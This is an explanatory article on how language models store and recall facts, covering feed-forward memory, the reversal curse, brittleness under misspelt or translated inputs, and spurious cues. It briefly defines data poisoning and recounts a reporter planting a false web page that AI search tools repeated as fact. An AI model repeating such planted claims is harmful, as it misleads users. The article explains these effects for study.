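# How robust is the knowledge stored in a language model's weights? Unfamiliar inputs, spurious cues, data poisoning and editing

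## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it also learns facts. For example, given the words "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weights are also called parameters, so researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone *parametric knowledge*.

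Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A model recalls the fact when it produces the object in response to a prompt that contains the subject and the relation. A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it for a particular question.

### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

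Many chatbots also search the web and add the text they find to the prompt, alongside the user's question. An answer that draws on this text isn't evidence of what the weights store. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim to people who asked.

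According to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*, the tools found the claim through web search, summarised it and cited the fake post as evidence. Germain had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's search data for the topic as a flat line. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace him with a page about a later contest, the AI answer still named Germain. He attributes this to the BBC article and the blog posts that had repeated his claim by then, which one would expect to raise its search ranking.

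Training could not have worked so fast, because publishing a page doesn't change the weights of a released model. Removing the page and its copies is enough to stop a search tool from retrieving them, but removing a falsehood from the weights requires retraining or editing the model.

### From the prompt to the answer

Recall from the weights begins with tokens, the words or parts of words into which software splits a text. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at every position:

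x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The term m comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" must therefore produce a high probability for "Paris", even though "France" is one position earlier.

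Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, testing each model on about 1,200 questions it answered correctly. They found that the early and middle layers add information associated with the subject to the vector at its last token. When they translated the vector for "Iron Man" in GPT-2's upper layers into words, they got "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In those layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring words at the subject's position were associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Zeroing ten successive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

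Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject itself lowered it by up to 60%, but at higher layers, so the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, then extract the attribute that the relation specifies. For 68% of the questions given to GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. That answer ranked about thousandth on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were selecting it from many associations. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that translating vectors from the middle of a network into words is approximate,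 and it is least reliable in the early layers.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The usual account of how a feed-forward layer adds an association comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out a constant term, they write the layer as

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector x is the layer's input at one position. Each kᵢ is a key, a row of the layer's first weight matrix, and the dot product x · kᵢ is large when x points the same way as the key. The function f, which is ReLU in the model studied, sets negative dot products to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each vᵢ is a value, the corresponding row of the second matrix. The layer multiplies each value by f(x · kᵢ) and sums the results over all its key-value pairs.

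For example, if three pairs have matches with x of 2, −1 and 0.5, the function f turns these into 2, 0 and 0.5, so the layer outputs 2v₁ + 0.5v₃. If v₁ points towards "Paris" and v₃ towards "Europe", this output moves the vector mainly towards "Paris".

To see what real keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They collected the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every set. One key in the bottom layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's best-matching passage in only about 3.5% of cases, though chance would give 0.0004%.

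A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single pair. So although the formula is exact, the idea that one pair holds one fact is a doubtful interpretation. This experiment was about next-word patterns in general, and other researchers extended the account to facts in 2022.

Recent papers still use this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restores the constant terms and presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the weights to the wiring of a switchboard, which connects some features to others. Superposition complicates the account, because models represent far more features than they have neurons and so spread each feature over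 many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) leaves superposition out of its diagram to keep the diagram legible.

### What later work has changed

This account dates from 2020 to 2023 and is based largely on GPT-style models. Later researchers have kept much of the outline but disagree about where the facts are stored.

Choe and colleagues compared 17 models by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a prompt and then restores one component at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen and DeepSeek. However, the evidence for a real difference between families is limited. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is built on Qwen, and the effect hardly dropped when they fed corrupted activations to the attention layers in question. Attention appeared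 more important again only when they set the layers' output to zero.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vector through a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers. Across 2,000 facts per model, the minimal paths averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial vector lookup as a layer. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

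Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper path to the same answer for roughly four facts in five. They conclude that the view of facts as sitting in specific feed-forward layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their case against a single location is stronger than their case for backup routes, because the deeper paths appeared only under intervention and nobody knows whether a model uses them otherwise.

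In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that stores facts in the vectors representing subjects, rather than in the feed-forward layer. They trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's learned vector came to resemble a sum of the vectors for its answers, as if the vector for France were the sum of those for Paris, the euro and the French language. The feed-forward layer only selected the part that the relation called for. To check this, they froze the trained layer and built subject vectors for a new set of facts. The model answered many of the new questions correctly with no retraining, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

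With this arrangement, the subject vectors' length needs to grow only as R log N for N subjects and R relations, whereas a model with fixed random subject vectors needs a number of other weights that grows as N × R. In five real language models, the same researchers could read many answers directly off the subject's vector, most successfully in layers 50–80% of the way up the network. This evidence is correlational, and they have not shown that large models select facts by this mechanism.

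### How stored facts go wrong

No rule leads from "France" to "Paris", so a model has to store the link directly. *Memorisation* means storing details of particular training examples rather than a rule that covers many of them. A model can memorise only a limited amount, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of two to four bits of factual information per weight.

A model trained on the fact only in encyclopedia prose may later be asked about it in a riddle or a misspelt text message. This difference between training inputs and later inputs is called a *distribution shift*. A *spurious cue* is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a model that relies on city size to identify capitals would be right about France but wrong about Australia, whose largest city is not its capital.

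People can also interfere on purpose. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen content in training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants, for instance by publishing thousands of pages with the false statement that Lyon is the capital of France. *Knowledge editing* means making a small, targeted change to a trained model's weights to alter one or more stored facts, which can either correct an error or introduce one.

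### Four ways to test whether a model holds a fact

One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and an incorrect next token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the tester checks whether the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon". The comparison takes little compute and gives a graded result, but the result depends on which wrong answer is used. "Paris" can be more probable than "Lyon" but less probable than some third word.

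In free generation, the model answers in its own words and a grader marks the result, so researchers don't have to choose a rival answer for comparison. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew eight answers to each question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. Free generation comes closest to what a user sees, but it can understate what the weights contain, because a model trained to be cautious may decline to answer. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of otherwise correct answers.

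These two tests can give different results for the same fact in an overloaded model. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their one-layer model vectors too short for its facts, 78–84% of its mistakes were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as naming France's currency when asked for its capital. In one such model, when the right answer didn't rank first, it typically ranked about third out of 4,096. Such a fact would usually count as held in a comparison with a random rival, but as missing in free generation.

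A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations rather than its output. It can be used to test, for example, whether "Paris" can be predicted from the vector for "France". Ravfogel and colleagues ran probes on facts from an independent benchmark, keeping only those where the model already ranked the right answer among its top three. In three models, the probes ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes therefore missed nearly half of the facts that the models' outputs suggested were stored, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

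The last test sets a task that depends on the fact without asking for it, such as naming the river that runs through the French capital. The model must first recall Paris and then recall its river. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, to answer such chained questions directly, the kind of model they study needs either feed-forward layers that grow with the number of stored facts or vectors that grow exponentially with the number of links in the chain. If the model writes out the intermediate answers, the required size falls back close to what a single question needs. A model may therefore store both facts and still fail the task, or pass it because it memorised "the Seine" as a fact about France.

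Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, show most clearly how far the results of different tests of a model's knowledge can diverge. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed the stricter test on 25–33%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a model had to succeed on only one of two prompts to show encoding but on all four questions to show knowledge. But across the models, reasoning first let them recall 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had not recalled directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were missing.

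The near-complete storage applies to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. The weights have gaps on more obscure matters. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the field and one genuine work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

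## What happens when a question takes an unfamiliar form

A model that correctly completes "The capital of France is" may fail when someone misspells "France" or asks which country has Paris as its capital. This is partly because the sentences that state a fact in the training data affect which questions about it the model can later answer.

### One wording or many

Nobody can count all the ways the web states a real fact, so in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and generated short biographies of them. Each biography gave six details, including birth city, university and employer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model on the biographies and then on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

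When each person had one biography, the model could reproduce the text but answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, it answered about 97% correctly.

Probes of the model's activations suggested why. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict a person's employer only from activations late in the biography, close to where the employer's name would appear. The model had learned how a particular text continues. When it had trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could predict the employer from the activations at the person's name, which is all that a question supplies. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies for some people improved answers about others who had only one, so the model had learned a more general way of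 storing details under a name.

These were small models trained on artificial text, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. A famous fact resembles the five-biography case because it appears in many wordings, while a fact from a single obscure page is closer to the one-biography case. Facts that researchers insert by editing the weights are also closer to the one-biography case, since the edit often fails when they reword the question.

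### Reversed questions

The order in which the training text presents a fact also matters. In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2", Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model a person's details and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even after training on such questions about other people, unless the training biographies put the name after the details.

In the same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse*. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to answer with A when the question gives B. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This fits the account of recall in which a model gathers attributes at the subject's last token. Text about Tom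 Cruise trains the model to add his mother's name at the last token of his name, but does little to add his name to the vector that represents "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

Recent models still show the gap, though it is smaller. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, a direct question asks for the name that came later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that came first. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. However, the order in one Wikipedia passage is only a rough guide to the order in training, because other pages may state the fact the other way round.

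Calderon and colleagues argue that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Their evidence is that the difficulty disappears in multiple-choice questions, where nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both.

This inference is open to doubt, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer into the prompt. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options include the correct answer, Love and Money, and Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. A model can take each band and recall who founded it, which is the direction it learned from Wikipedia. A correct choice therefore shows that the weights link Paterson to Love and Money, but not that the model can produce the band's name from his.

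### Questions that need two facts

Some questions are unfamiliar because they combine facts that appear separately in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could reliably recall people's birth dates but fail to say whether someone's birth month was an even number. It succeeded only if it wrote out the month first and had been trained on examples of doing so.

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested this by training larger models on pairs of invented facts, such as the name of a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. The models could give the birthplace of a person's spouse if they first wrote down the spouse's name, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

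The three researchers reported in a 2025 revision that models could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. Models can therefore do two-hop recall without writing out the steps, but their success depends on how they learned the two facts. This may be partly because a model has to identify the spouse before it reaches the layers that supply facts about that spouse, and facts learned from a few training documents may be available in only some of those layers.

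### Misspelt, reordered and translated statements

The experiments with invented people changed the training data, but Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed only the input to trained models. They tested ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, on true and false statements from four benchmarks.

They altered the statements in ways that should leave the facts intact. They made one to five random character edits to each statement, or inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters. They imitated the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have") and used a translation model to produce French and Spanish versions. They also negated statements, which reverses whether each one is true.

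To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the statement and P is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A higher value means the text is less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues checked this measure against the training data of OLMo, which is public. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to share fewer six-token sequences with the training text (correlation −0.69).

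They then measured how well three methods could tell true statements from false ones. Two were probes on the activations at the statement's last token, one a linear classifier and the other a small neural network. For the third, called P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

The result for each method is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

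The most important design choice was to retrain the probes on each altered version of the statements. Earlier researchers had mostly trained a probe on one set of statements and tested it on another. If such a probe fails, the model may still separate true statements from false ones in a way the probe never learned. For example, other researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but the retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals.

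On the simplest benchmark, a set of short statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the perplexity. With the neural-network probe, the fitted line sloped downwards in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Translation was an exception, because it lowered the AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity therefore fails to detect at least one kind of unfamiliar input that lowers the AUC, although machine-translation errors may account for some of the drop.

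### What the slopes can and cannot show

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope β of a straight line fitted to AUC against average perplexity. These are the slopes for the simple true/false statements:

| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
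| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

With the neural-network probe, the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on the other benchmarks are −0.46 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), −0.77 on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and −1.76 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). At face value, the model's knowledge of MMLU subjects is about four times as fragile as its knowledge of simple facts.

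That comparison is unsafe because Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised but do not explain the scale. If they had rescaled both AUC and perplexity to a standard deviation of 1 within each fit, the slope would equal the correlation between them and could not go below −1. Many of the slopes do, including the one for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU (−5.30), so they must have used some other scale. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU also changes from −1.76 in the comparison of benchmarks to −0.53 in a later analysis with the same type of probe. The selection of questions may differ between the two, but a threefold change shows that the size of a slope is hard to interpret by itself.

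Statement length could also distort comparisons. Among the MMLU subjects, the slope is about −2.0 for high-school world history and −0.57 for sociology. Haller and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how robustly the model learned the two subjects, but the history statements are more than ten times as long on average. A few typos barely change the average perplexity of a long passage, so the same loss of AUC can produce a much steeper slope.

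The direction of the slopes is more informative, although a flat line can be misleading too, because a method that barely works on the original statements has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, which started with an AUC of 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. A similar effect may explain the slopes of zero for Gemma's linear probe.

The effect of model size depends on the method. With the neural-network probe, Llama 3.1 70B declines most steeply of all ten models. With P(True), it declines less than the 3B and 8B models on the simple statements, and about as much as they do on two of the other benchmarks. The choice of layers may have put the 70B model at a disadvantage. The researchers tried six layers per model and kept the one that worked best on the unaltered statements. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, none of the six lay between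 layer 28 and the last eight, so the researchers never probed the middle of the network.

On only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their standard form, the AUC was higher than on the full set, but it declined at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. This comparison is safer because it uses the same model, benchmark and method. A correct answer to the standard question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can judge the same fact in an altered statement.

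### Facts not stored and facts not recalled

Haller and colleagues conclude that models hold knowledge in a shallow form tied to the wording of their training data. Calderon and colleagues (February 2026) say the problem is mostly with recall. They sorted facts by whether the model stored them and whether it could answer all four questions about each fact, either immediately or after reasoning. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group.

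| Model | Not stored | Stored, recalled at once | Stored, recalled only after reasoning | Stored, not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
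| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The rows fall slightly short of 100% because models sometimes worked out a fact they had not shown they stored. In ten of the 13 models, most of the failures that remain after reasoning are failures of recall, from 58% in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 mini to 88% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three smallest Gemma models, missing facts account for more of these failures than recall does.

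Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that increasing a model's size helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them, but their figures also show a considerable gain in recall. The 1B model immediately recalls about 6% of the facts it stores, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Recall failures make up a larger share of the errors in larger models partly because those models store many more facts that they could fail to recall.

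The difference between storage and recall is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it immediately recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. However, every subject in this test has a Wikipedia article, so the test covers nothing as obscure as the little-cited computer scientists in Li's benchmark.

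Reasoning seems to help a model mainly by letting it reach facts it already stores, perhaps because it writes down related details that act as cues. In models that developers had trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, but less than 20% of the facts they did not store. This suggests that the models were not mainly deducing answers from other facts. Their answers also became more consistently correct, so Calderon and colleagues largely rule out the explanation that reasoning helps these models by making their answers more varied, and one of the eight attempts therefore more likely to be right.

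The Gemma models had no such training, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompting, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. The gain may therefore depend on training for reasoning, although the two groups of models also differ in size and data.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from two meanings of "knowledge". Haller and colleagues probe activations, which a model computes afresh for every statement, while Calderon and colleagues test what is stored in the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. If typos stop a probe from separating true statements from false ones, they have not removed anything from the weights. The model has failed to get from the altered words to the information it used before, which Calderon and colleagues would call a recall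 failure.

However, an AUC measures performance across a whole set of statements, and a probe could achieve a high AUC partly by detecting which statements sound plausible. A high AUC on the original statements therefore doesn't prove that the model stores each individual fact.

A failing probe proves even less, because the information may be at another token or in another layer. Haller and colleagues looked only at the last token, and changing the word order also changes which word comes last. Random edits can also make a true statement false, for instance by turning 1912 into 1913, while it is still labelled true. The earlier result that probes missed nearly half of the facts that models could output also suggests that a probe can fail even when the model has the information.

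Still, the decline isn't just a fault of the probes, because P(True), which relies on the model's own answer rather than a probe, also declined as perplexity rose. On negated statements, the retrained probes separated true from false as well as they did on the originals, while P(True) became noticeably worse. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the model did not use it in its answer.

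The two groups report different results on wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests across models and formats. But both versions were fluent English with correctly spelt names, so they were much closer to ordinary text than a sentence with punctuation every five characters. The tests also compared overall performance, so they would not detect a rewording that made some facts harder to recall and an equal number easier.

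The accounts differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. Calderon and colleagues expect gains from reasoning and from better training after pretraining. Haller and colleagues want more robust representations, but doubt that more training text on a subject would produce them, because in their tests representations were no more robust for subjects with lower perplexity. That doubt doesn't contradict the biography experiments, because perplexity reflects how familiar a text looks to the model, not how many different wordings of each fact it has seen.

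Letting a model correct a garbled statement before judging whether it is true would be one way to test the two remedies. If accuracy returned to its original level, the stored fact would be sound and the model's difficulty would be in reading the input. Otherwise, the result would support the view that the knowledge itself is fragile.

### The Factual Robustness Score

A model's recall of a fact can also be unreliable when the question stays the same. A setting called *temperature* controls how the model chooses the next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At 1 it draws at random according to its probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. If the right answer is only slightly more probable than a rival, perhaps one that often appears near the subject in training text, a small rise in temperature is enough to produce errors.

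Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, turned this into a *Factual Robustness Score*, or FRS. They collected 1,000 correct answers per model from each of three question sets, all given at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2, up to 2, and asked each question ten times at every step. The breaking temperature t is the first one at which fewer than half of the ten answers are right. The score combines t with H, the entropy of the original answer, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over different tokens. H runs from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (spread evenly over ten):

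f = (1 − H)ᵈ (t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The exponent d sets how heavily the score penalises uncertainty. If d = 1 and an answer with H = 0.1 breaks at t = 1, then f = 0.9 × 2 − 0.1/2 = 1.75, and the FRS is 2.75/3.75, or about 0.73. If the same answer had broken at 0.4, its score would have been about 0.69. A large difference in breaking temperature can therefore change the score only slightly.

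With d = 1, the average score was 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.92 for GPT-4o mini and 0.94 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The larger model did better within each family, but the smaller Qwen model beat the larger Llama. The scoring exaggerates the gaps between models, because Fastowski and colleagues gave a score of 1 to every answer that had not broken by temperature 2, while their formula gives at most 0.8 to an answer that broke within the tested range. An average of 0.94 therefore means that at least two thirds of the answers never broke.

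Numbers were among the most stable answers, and people's names were the least stable. The researchers suggest this is because a year or a quantity often takes fewer tokens, so fewer random choices can go wrong. If so, the score partly measures the length of the answer. It also doesn't measure the effect of rewording, because the question never changes. A model could answer the usual question correctly at a high temperature and still fail when someone reverses it.

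### How real questions change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural variation in the prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared English prompts from different months, kinds of users and regions. In a small sample they read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. Heavy users often sent variations on a template.

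To measure the effect, the researchers trained open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on prompts and answers from one period, user group or region. They then tested each model on prompts from a different source, alongside a model trained on prompts from that source, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better response. On average, the model with mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons. A model loses a comparison whenever its answer is somewhat worse, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The mismatched models lost about 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the time period differed, but lost about 88% and won no more than 2% when the user group or region differed.

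The amount of change in the prompts does not explain this difference. Losses were twice as high across user groups as across periods, even though the researchers' preferred measure showed that prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. However, in the comparisons over time, both models could draw on the same earlier months, which would make the models more alike.

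Seegmiller and Preum tested how well models follow instructions, not whether they recall facts, so their results are only indirect evidence here. They found that the requests a model receives can move away from its training data within months, and that perplexity hardly distinguished these natural changes from the differences between random samples of prompts. Perplexity may therefore be good at detecting garbled text but poor at detecting when real users have begun to ask different things.

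Facts can also change over time. A model's weights keep the answer that was correct when training ended, and rewording the question will not bring out a later one. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing facts that stay fixed or by putting a date in the question, as when they asked how many iPhone 11s Apple had sold by March 2022. Recent events still caused problems. When asked which institution had received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the loan dated from December 2022 and declined to answer. The correct answer was the American Museum of Natural History.

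## Memorisation and spurious cues

A model can also give a wrong answer because it learned a shortcut that worked on its training data. Researchers worked out how this happens mainly by studying classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories, and later applied the idea to facts in language models.

Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 labelled photographs. In 950 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. The background is a spurious cue, but a model that uses only this cue still labels 950 photographs correctly.

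Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*. For each photograph, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. If the model predicts the label from the background with 99% confidence, each of the 950 ordinary photographs adds about 0.01 to the total and each of the 50 exceptions adds about 4.6. The exceptions therefore make up 96% of the loss, although they are only 5% of the data. This pushes the model towards any feature that predicts their labels correctly, and the animal's shape would do so for all of them.

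However, each photograph also has unique details, such as an unusual cloud. A model with enough weights can link the details of each exception to its label. Training error then falls to zero and hardly any loss remains, so further training does little to make the model learn the shape.

A test on new photographs from the same source would barely reveal the problem, because the model would still score about 95%. But if cows and camels appeared equally often on both backgrounds, accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing, because the background would no longer predict the animal and the memorised details wouldn't recur.

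### When a model learns the cue first

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, turned this kind of example into a formal model. The label y is +1 or −1 (cow or camel), and so is the attribute a (grass or sand). In training, a equals y with probability ρ, which is above one half. In testing, that probability is exactly one half. Each input has three parts:

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

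The core feature x_y is the label plus some noise, like the pixels that show the animal. The spurious feature x_a is the attribute plus some noise, like the pixels that show the background. The last part, ε, is a list of d random numbers with standard deviation σ, which stand for the details of one photograph. The factor γ scales the spurious feature, and a larger γ makes it faster to learn.

Bayat and colleagues prove two results for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If σ shrinks to zero, leaving no individual details to memorise, the model ends up relying on the core feature and classifies new cases correctly. If the details remain, the model predicts a instead of y for new cases, provided that

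d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m)

Here n is the number of training examples, and m = ρn is the number that the cue fits. The condition on d ensures that the details of different examples barely overlap, so the model can memorise one without disturbing the others. The condition on γ ensures that the model learns the cue before the other features. For example, if the cue fits 950 examples, d is 3,800 and σ is 1, then √(d/m) is 2 and γ must be well above 2. If the cue fits 95,000 examples, the threshold drops to 0.2, so the model can learn even a fairly weak cue first if it fits enough of the data.

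In a simulation with ρ = 0.9 and γ = 5, the model learned the spurious cue first whether or not it could memorise examples. When the examples had no individual details to memorise, the model switched to the core feature once it was getting only the exceptions to the cue wrong. When the examples did have such details, it memorised the exceptions and kept relying on the cue. The lasting harm in this setting therefore came from the cue and memorisation together.

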